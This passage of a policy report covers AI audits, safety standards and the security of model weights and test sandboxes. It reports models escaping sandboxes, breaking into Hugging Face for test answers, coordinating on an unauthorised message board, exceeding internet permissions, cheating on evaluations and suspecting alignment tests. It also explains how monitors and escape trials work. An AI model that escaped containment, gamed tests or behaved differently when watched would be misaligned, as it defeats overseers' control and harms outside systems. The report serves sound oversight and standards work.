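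Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up part of this idea in an essay of 12 September, proposing that third-party evaluators verify whether developers keep their safety commitments. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. An evaluator working inside a company could watch decisions as they happen instead of reconstructing them later. But the evaluator would also depend on the company every day for access and cooperation, which makes it harder to stay independent.

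### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its other name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Five of the six companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023; xAI had not. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which contains four commitments:

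1. The company puts "robust internal controls" in place to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
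3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices. The accord creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though its text says it may make sense to make these steps law later. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the accord a self-regulatory framework. *US AI accord* (Business Standard) points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

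### Deadlines for an audit without criteria

The White House set up a task force to address the questions the accord left open. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day window for its work. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which is close to what an auditor would examine.

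The task force met the signatories on 3 December, and SpaceX attended as the parent company of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed on.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company has formed an internal team and hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Each company has announced a process for putting its internal controls in place |
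| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for the controls are in place |
| 31 January 2027 | An independent board committee has met to review compliance (the companies "will aim" for this) |
| 12 February 2027 | The task force's 120 days end, counting from its charter |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding but says the meeting "adds heft" to it. The dates make the promise easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. A promise to adopt "robust" controls would not, by itself, show when a company was late.

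A company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may accept the job without knowing what it will have to check. Hiring the auditor early could be useful if it spots untestable controls and the company rewrites them. But an auditor that helps write the standard will later be judging its own work. The announced dates also don't include one for a first audit report, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

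AI companies have a deadline for hiring external auditors, but the auditors have no agreed test to apply. The FAA made a similar mistake in 1974, when it gave airlines a deadline for installing a warning device that was not ready. The likely result of the AI audits is a favourable report that readers take to mean more than it does.

### What an auditor can check

If a developer claims its monitoring software will catch a model that tries to get into a computer system without permission, an auditor can check whether the software exists and is running. With enough access, the auditor can also plant some attempts and count how many the software catches. But under the accord, the audit covers only whether the controls are operating as the company intends, not whether the company has set itself a demanding enough target.

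A simple calculation shows how little a favourable report could mean. If the software misses a share m of all attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it catches all n planted attempts is

(1 − m)ⁿ

In a hypothetical example, one company's minimum standard allows the software to miss no more than 1 per cent of attempts. To be 95 per cent confident that the software meets this standard, the auditor needs 299 planted attempts without a single miss, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. A second company's standard allows the software to miss 10 per cent, so its auditor needs only 29 planted attempts, and the audit would be cheaper. Both auditors could truthfully report that the controls were operating as intended, even if the second company's software missed attempts ten times as often.

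The calculation assumes that planted attempts resemble real ones, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to hold back its release. The model still answered correctly, so an auditor who saw only its answers would have missed the signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. OpenAI reports at least moderate signs of this suspicion in the model's written reasoning in 52 per cent of those samples, compared with none in the versions without that pressure.

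Minimum standards can be useful even when they differ between companies. If the companies publish them, outsiders can compare the targets and press the company with the weakest ones to explain them. An auditor can also compare a company's behaviour with its published safety framework or with the law, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. But under the accord's four commitments, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the board, and there is no mention of publishing them. People outside the company who bear the risk could learn that an audit took place without learning what it covered.

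### What happens after a bad audit

Under the accord, the company has to fix the problems an auditor finds, and its board committee has to make sure it does. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might also be able to punish a company that breaks its promises, because those promises are public. Cato likes this arrangement because companies can choose their own auditor without the government having to license auditors first, and because an auditor may find a faulty process before it hurts anyone.

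The threat is probably weaker than it looks. An agency can easily show that a company missed a deadline for hiring an auditor, but would have more trouble proving that the company's controls were not "robust". Cato itself asks which agency or document would decide whether they were, and whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action. Without an answer, a developer cannot know how much an audit would benefit it. A company that fears punishment for breaking its own rules also has a reason to write modest ones, as with California's law on safety frameworks.

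The accord could affect companies that never signed it. Cato thinks courts might come to treat it as an industry custom, although this would take time and litigation. Smaller developers would then be held to rules they had no part in writing. A court could also decide that the signatories' own minimum standards were too low, since Hand held in the case about tugboat radios that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

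### Who pays the auditor

AI developers will hire their own auditors. Manufacturers likewise pay UL to test their products, but UL tests them against a published standard. If a client can both choose the auditor and write the criteria, an auditor known for strictness may end up with no clients.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they check. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. The new body would be a non-profit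 that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards.

Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which already test products or models for others. They know from experience how testing goes wrong, but their employers could gain from a large market for audits. This makes the recommendations on independence more persuasive, since they would restrict auditors as well as developers.

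### Four levels of assurance

Two companies could both announce that they passed an audit, even if one auditor spent a week with a finished model and the other interviewed staff and read internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about one particular system.
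- At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company as a whole.
- AAL-3 continues in the same direction. The auditor takes fewer assumptions on trust and examines a wider range of the company's systems and procedures.
- At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important.

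The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 is good at finding honest mistakes but could miss deliberate concealment. The accord does not specify a level, so a company could presumably satisfy it with AAL-1.

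Deeper audits would require developers to show auditors material they normally guard closely, such as the inner workings of a model, details of its training, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power. Competitors and spies would also value this material. The proposed solution is to let only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive items, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. Financial auditors and outside computer security testers already work under such terms.

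AI audits may also go out of date much faster than financial ones. According to Brundage and colleagues, a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it, and people change how they use it. They suggest that each finding state its assumptions and expire when one no longer holds. The auditor would examine slow-changing matters such as company culture periodically, return after a serious incident or a new release, and monitor the rest automatically.

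The assurance levels are a proposal and have no official status. They describe how far a reader can rely on an audit and don't set safety requirements for companies, so a developer with poor safeguards could undergo a thorough AAL-2 audit and receive a highly critical report.

### OpenAI's rules for reporting

OpenAI published its evaluation playbook on 29 May 2026, partly in the hope of influencing national and international standards. It covers tests of models and safeguards, not audits of a whole company. Its main recommendation is that evaluators state exactly what claim a test supports, because the right set-up depends on the claim.

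To measure a model's best performance, an evaluator should use the most helpful software and the largest budget that a capable user might reasonably have. When comparing two models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. A test of safeguards should copy the strongest attack that the people the company is worried about could realistically carry out. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should report that score as a lower bound.

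The playbook also lists faults that evaluators should look for. A model may cheat, refuse to answer, know the answers from its training, or deliberately do badly. The tasks themselves may also be faulty. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, for example, the model at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from cheating.

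This covers most of what a reporting standard for capability evaluations would need, and OpenAI has put some of it into practice. Since GPT-5, it has given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' written reasoning, which let Apollo find reasoning in which GPT-5.5 described its situation as a possible test. But OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to run at least one test of its models through Codex. This is sensible if many customers use Codex, and it should prevent evaluators from underestimating the models, but it also lets OpenAI influence how its own models are tested. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company prefers.

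The playbook sets no pass mark and no consequences for a poor result. OpenAI allows evaluators to leave out details for security or confidentiality reasons. That exception is reasonable for instructions that would help an attacker, but a standards body would have to decide which details it should cover.

### The Appia Foundation

The Appia Foundation is trying to turn general standards into criteria that an assessor can apply. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, announced it on 17 June with 13 initial members. They include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens, Mastercard, Nemko, which tests and certifies products, and Armilla AI, which is interested in insuring AI risks. Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI were not among the initial members.

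Appia plans two sets of specifications, one with requirements and guidance and the other with material for carrying out assessments. They are meant to be modular, so a company that builds a recruitment tool on another developer's model would check its own part and reuse the evidence that the model's developer had already supplied. This could save a great deal of repeated work, but an error in that evidence could affect every company further down the chain. Those companies would also need to know if the developer changed the model.

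The foundation's executive director, Craig Shank, described its purpose in terms of decisions about people's loans, jobs and children's schools. OpenAI expects Appia to cover frontier practices as well. The specifications will probably be more useful at first for ordinary products, because they can build on standards that ISO and others have already published. No standard sets a level at which a frontier model becomes too dangerous, so Appia has no such threshold to translate into criteria.

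The Linux Foundation announced no penalty for companies that fail an assessment, so pressure would have to come from customers and insurers. Armilla's chief executive expects shared criteria to help insurers price AI risks, in which case a poor result would cost a developer money. American building codes similarly gave UL's standards much of their force by making compliance a condition of doing business.

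### A standards body run by the developers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American organisation to test leading models before their developers release them. He wrote that the industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need expert staff and a lot of computing power. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it, Anthropic and Google were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

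Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modeling their planned standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. By late September, the companies intended to go ahead on their own and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) first reported, citing unnamed sources.

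The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Certification would settle one of the main questions about the White House accord, but it may come too late for the first round of audits, because the signatories have to hire auditors by 31 December, possibly before the new body exists.

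The founders had not said what the body could do to a member that failed a test. A broker that FINRA expels loses much of its business, but an AI developer that left a voluntary body could keep selling its models, and it might be most tempted to leave when a test went badly. The body would therefore need outside support, such as a government policy of buying only from members.

The other objection concerns who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but questioned whose interests they would protect. Cheit found the same problem on American standards committees, where employers or trade associations sponsored nearly all the members. The three companies have more relevant experience than almost anyone else, and a committee without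 them would probably write worse tests, but they can contribute without running the body.

OpenAI has a part in three of the four candidates.

| Candidate | Who writes it | Who pays | What the auditor sees | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance levels | Researchers, including some from testing organisations | Undecided; the paper wants alternatives to payment by the developer | More at each level | Full report to the board and sometimes a regulator |
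| OpenAI's playbook | OpenAI | Not covered | The model's written reasoning, where needed | No consequence |
| Appia's specifications | Member organisations | Supported by its members | Evidence from the supplier of each component | No penalty announced |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Mostly the industry, in Hassabis's proposal | Models before release | Powers not announced |

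The four could be used together. An auditor with a certificate from the Standards Authority might use Appia's criteria, follow the playbook in its report and state the assurance level on the first page. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The Paris call

In November 2026, six countries and ten AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to the Canadian news site BetaKit. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, to give early warning of problems and to shut systems down when they go wrong. Signatories also promised to develop and follow common technical standards.

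Cohere's signature is consistent with Gomez's earlier complaint, since he had objected to rules written by a few American competitors, not to testing itself. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit notes that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce the commitments.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside checks under both the Washington and Paris agreements. Google and Meta have promised them only under the Washington agreement, which lets each company choose its own auditor. Developers that signed neither agreement have not made these promises, but their models can also harm people.

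## Security of AI models and test environments

Auditors can check an AI developer's computer security against standards that are older than today's AI models. These standards deal well with common problems such as stolen passwords and outdated software. But AI developers also have to keep outsiders from stealing a model's weights, and keep a model under test from reaching computers outside the test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

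### What the established standards cover

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. A company that follows it assesses its own risks, chooses measures to reduce them and keeps checking that they work. An outside body can certify that the company does this.

SP 800-53, from the US standards institute NIST, is a catalogue of specific measures, called controls, for making systems harder to penetrate and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. An organisation selects controls, adapts them and fills in details such as time limits. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the catalogue as a common technical foundation for protecting AI systems with methods similar to those used for other software.

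Much of ordinary computer security also applies to AI models and test environments. A server that holds model weights needs updates, access rules and logs like any other server. A test environment also benefits from a rule that blocks all network traffic unless somebody has allowed it.

However, neither document specifies how strong an attacker an AI developer must be able to resist. Two companies could both hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and have very different protection, because each assessed its own risks. The documents also set no limit on how fast data may leave a system that holds model weights, and they include no test of whether a model can escape from its environment. Security companies have long run suspicious software in isolation, but a capable model may invent a new way out when the first one fails, which most malicious software does not do.

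### Why one measure cannot serve both aims

Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. The time a thief needs to copy them over a network is

time = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate of data

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. If the hardware lets out no more than one megabyte a second, copying one terabyte takes about 12 days. At ten kilobytes a second, it takes more than three years. The limit applies even to an employee with a valid password.

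Slowing a network connection does almost nothing to contain a model under test, because the commands for breaking into another computer may take up only a few kilobytes, which would pass through in less than a second. Disconnecting a test environment from the internet does not stop somebody from copying the model's weights from another server.

A developer's research ideas are also too small for a data limit to protect. RAND, an American research organisation, has studied this problem separately and notes that such ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

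### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the most widely used scale for protecting weights, which has five security levels defined by the attacker each should withstand. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons.

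| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples of measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access rules |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
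| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The definitions resemble a performance standard. But a company cannot test its defences against a real attack by a hostile state, so RAND also listed the minimum measures it thought each level required. Some of these are existing standards. SL3 includes NIST's SP 800-171, SL4 includes the "High" requirements for cloud services used by the US government, and SL5 requires protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence.

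The number of layers matters because a determined attacker will probably get through some of them. If each layer fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that all k layers fail is

pᵏ

If each security layer has a one-in-ten chance of failing and the layers fail independently, two layers fail together one time in 100, four one time in 10,000 and eight one time in 100 million. These figures are illustrative, and real layers are seldom fully independent. For example, if one administrator can switch off all eight layers, an attacker needs only that person's account to disable them.

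RAND based the levels mainly on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much less about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company should restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, and whether limits on output would work without harming ordinary use. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and described its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

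### Use in company frameworks and the EU Code

When RAND published its security levels, several developers had already promised stronger security for more dangerous models, but their frameworks contained no concrete plans for it. RAND offered the levels as a rough blueprint. In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended a RAND level for each of its capability thresholds.

Signatories to the EU Code also each set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their defences should stop. According to ALLAI (2025), the appropriate measures depend on that goal. For unreleased models, the Code's requirements include keeping a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights, preventing copying to devices the developer does not manage, and restricting physical access to data centres, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The speaker in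 the talk *The EU Code of Practice* said that RAND took part in the drafting, and described the Code as a kind of standard, "even though technically it's not a standard".

Stated security goals let outsiders compare companies' ambitions, but actual protection may be weaker. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights given after RAND's report, the speaker said some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, a practice that RAND's SL2 already rules out.

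Anthropic decided in spring 2026 that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

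### Two attempts at a standard

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 to AI through overlays, which select and modify its controls for a particular kind of system. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and planned five overlays, one of them for companies that develop AI. The developers' overlay would link the controls to NIST's advice on secure software and on the misuse of AI models, but in January 2026 NIST listed this work as "resources pending".

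That month NIST released an annotated outline for a different overlay, on predictive AI, which covers uses such as sorting job applications and assessing loans. NIST (2026) asked for comments on the outline's structure and level of detail. The outline was still the latest draft listed on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in late October. NIST had renamed the project by then because an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

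The overlays could eventually be easier to update than most standards. NIST keeps the SP 800-53 controls in an online dataset and accepts comments on them at any time, so it can update them without waiting for a new edition of the whole document.

The other attempt, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), is a preliminary draft for SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale. It comes from members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. No recognised standards body has adopted the draft, which is written as an overlay on SP 800-53.

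The draft would cut the whole development network off from outside networks. Inside it, even more isolated areas called weight enclaves would hold the most sensitive models and run only approved, digitally signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights if every other defence failed. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

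The Security Level 5 (SL5) task force began with measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features, because a company cannot add them quickly in an emergency. This long lead time is a good reason to write a standard before most companies need it. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a change of course, AI will be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

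Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has planted. They left measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI for a later version, although they expect defences against states to help with this too. Four months after they published the draft, a developer's own models carried out an intrusion.

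### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's technical report describes the test setting as "a secure environment", and the company had tested the sandbox beforehand.

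The weak point was a shared internal service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes and had its own limited internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to their test tasks. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

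Models rarely gave up on tasks they could not solve, and some looked for a way around them. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also failed to act on several earlier warning signs. One team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage of the package service in early July did not understand how serious this was. They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. A security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, 54 days after the first known internet access.

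OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, although OpenAI had improved that version using what it learned from the incident.

### Anthropic's tests at outside organisations

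OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The outside organisation running the tests had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out. Anthropic had relied mainly on that setting to keep them isolated.

The models had been told that they had no internet access and that their surroundings were simulated, and they may have explained away evidence to the contrary. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar quotes Anthropic's statement that one model recognised that its action would be a real attack if the environment were real, but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. According to the letter, the earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic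 began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Casar's office doubted that the company would have found the incidents on its own.

On 4 August the UK's AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so better isolation would not have helped.

| Tests | Intended internet access | What went wrong | Main response |
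|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | None | Models got out through a shared service | Stronger barriers, wider monitoring |
| Claude at an outside organisation | None | Somebody left the connection open | Checks before each test, live monitoring |
| Claude Mythos 5 at AISI | Allowed | The model went beyond its permission | Case-by-case decision on whether monitors can stop such a run |

### What the companies changed

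OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back its largest run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all tests and reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models, so a competitor that skips it saves a good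 deal of money.

Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a set of practices. One practice is to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the first wording still applies, but the second is false and gives the model a reason to think that nothing it sees is real.

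The companies are also trying to make the models less likely to misbehave when isolation fails. OpenAI built simulated tests that gave models a chance to attack nearby systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and the newer Astra never did. That is encouraging, but a model may behave differently in a simulation. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in its own incidents. Developers therefore need isolation that works when a model misbehaves.

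### Isolation from the internet as a worked example

Under the White House accord, each company's controls should ensure that its models do not break into technical systems. Anthropic has made this more specific for test environments, saying that by default a hacking test should run in a sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model itself. The evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. OpenAI's version is that a single security failure must not be enough to let a model reach the internet.

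The simplest check is to try to reach a range of outside addresses from inside the sandbox, where every attempt should fail. This takes little time and would have revealed the open connection in the tests of Claude. OpenAI's sandbox might have passed, because its flaws were unknown and appeared only when a model attacked the service.

Evaluators therefore also need to let the model try to escape. Anthropic recommends doing this without internet access and under close human supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. By the same calculation as for the planted attempts in an audit, the true escape rate could still be as high as 1 per cent after 300 trials without an escape. An evaluator who then ran the real test 10,000 times could expect up to 100 escapes. To get that number below one, they would need about 30,000 trials without an escape. Even this is optimistic, because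 OpenAI's agents told each other about the routes they had found, so one escape made others more likely.

A more practical approach is for testers to assume that something will fail. They can take control of one component at a time, such as the package service, and check whether they can reach the internet from there. An environment with 20 components needs 20 such tests, far fewer than 30,000. This would test OpenAI's promise directly, without requiring testers to know which flaw an attacker will find, but it covers only the components they thought to list.

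Finally, evaluators can measure how quickly monitoring detects and stops an escape by staging one without warning the staff on duty. OpenAI's investigation in July began 11 days after the agents regained internet access through the rebuilt service, and Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months.

The company can do all of these checks itself, but Anthropic's experience shows why that is not enough. Its internal environments were better protected than those of its outside testers, and it had generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards. Government institutes and private evaluators have the skills to check a developer, but they also run tests, so someone else would have to check their environments. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour in OpenAI's incident, and Anthropic planned to work with METR on its own incident, but both reviews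 came after the damage. To prevent an incident, an auditor would need access to the network settings and test records, and permission to stage an escape.

A standard would have to settle at least the following points:

- **Scope.** It would state which models and tests it covers, including tests at outside organisations and training runs that use tools.
- **Meaning of isolation.** It would count an indirect route, such as a shared service with its own connection, as internet access.
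- **Barriers.** It would require that no single failure opens a route out, and define what makes two barriers independent.
- **Checks.** It would fix when to test the connection, how many escape trials to run and how much computing power to give the model in each.
- **Response.** It would set a maximum time for detecting and stopping an escape, and say who can restart the test.
- **Exceptions.** It would set conditions for tests that need the internet, such as live monitoring and a written list of permitted targets.

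The requirement for barriers could be a performance standard that lets the company decide how to design them. The escape trials are harder to standardise because each new model may be better at escaping than the last, whereas the artificial finger in the CPSC's table saw test stays the same from year to year. A pass would have to apply to a particular model in a particular environment and expire when either changed.

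Sandboxing is probably one of the most suitable measures for an early standard among those AI developers have adopted. A standards committee would not need to agree on how dangerous a model is, because an outsider can observe whether data has left the sandbox. The committee could first publish the check of the sandbox's connections, then add trials of whether a model can escape once evaluators have more experience.

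### Secrecy and the evidence for a standard

Security differs from the other measures because publishing its details in full can weaken it. Deere could give away its tractor frame design without making any tractor more likely to overturn, but a developer that published a map of its network and a list of its monitors would help attackers. RAND accepts that companies have information they cannot responsibly share, and one of its SL4 measures is to treat details of the weight security system as sensitive.

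Standards committees usually start from what companies already do, but they can see little of how AI companies secure their models. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting model weights, had to give her own estimate of the situation because nobody had stated it publicly. The EU Code adds only a little to the public record. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when this is needed to reduce risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says full reports with the dangerous details removed would be better, but still calls the summaries a significant improvement.

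Attacks are kept secret as well as defences. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. Published cases therefore understate the danger, and nobody outside government can check whether SL4 measures stop the attackers they are meant to stop. Thefts of model weights are also harder to count than the tractor deaths Sweden could compare before and after it required frames, because a company may not know that its weights have been stolen.

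Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is withholding a detail because it would help an attacker or because it would reveal the company's carelessness.

The events of July suggest that a company can describe a failure once it has repaired the flaw and warned others who are exposed to it. OpenAI disclosed its failure on 21 July, and within ten days Anthropic had searched its own records and reported three incidents. Anthropic later used OpenAI's published details to build simulated tests for its own models. OpenAI did not have to reveal its current defences for either step. Describing a specific failure in this way may teach competitors more than a general account of the company's security would.

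A standards body could also work with confidential evidence. The SL5 Task Force held workshops with security staff from competing developers and published the resulting requirements without saying which company met them. Such a group can learn things that a public committee could not. But outsiders cannot see the evidence, so they have to trust that the group did not set the requirements at a level its members already found comfortable.

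Companies could safely publish some results while keeping their methods secret, such as how many staged escapes their monitors detected, how long each one took to stop, and whether an outside tester confirmed the figures. With several years of such results from different companies, a committee could find out which kinds of protection work without learning exactly how any company's network is built.

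## The dispute over acting before standards exist in AI

AI developers mostly test and secure their models without a technical standard to follow. Supporters of acting early think it protects people sooner and helps the committees that later write standards learn what works. Critics reply that companies drop promises when they become expensive, and that the largest developers will turn their own practices into rules for everyone else.

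### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, two older industries in which groups of companies working together have been key to improving safety. They argue that voluntary initiatives can apply AI companies' expertise and money to new risks without overburdening the companies. They make five recommendations to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, and two to national regulators.

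Aviation has good examples of voluntary safety work. American pilots can report their own mistakes and near misses through a system called ASRS. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot who used it says people trust it because the reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and no commercial interest in the outcome. NASA also protects the pilot's identity, and a pilot who files promptly gets limited immunity for an unintended violation. Industry, labour and government organisations formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 to look for trends in safety data, according to University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025).

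Both examples depend on a public authority. The FAA can offer pilots immunity only because it could otherwise penalise them. Congress had also created a federal aviation authority, with its own Air Safety Board, almost 60 years before the Commercial Aviation Safety Team began. So the two schemes are good evidence that voluntary cooperation can add to an established regulator's work, but weak evidence that it can do the job of a regulator that does not exist yet.

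Aviation is also much more exposed to market forces than nuclear power, where natural monopolies are stronger, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out. A nuclear operator that shares a safety lesson probably loses little to competitors. AI developers compete more like airlines, so the nuclear lessons may be harder to apply to them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard.

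### Private standards as a second-best

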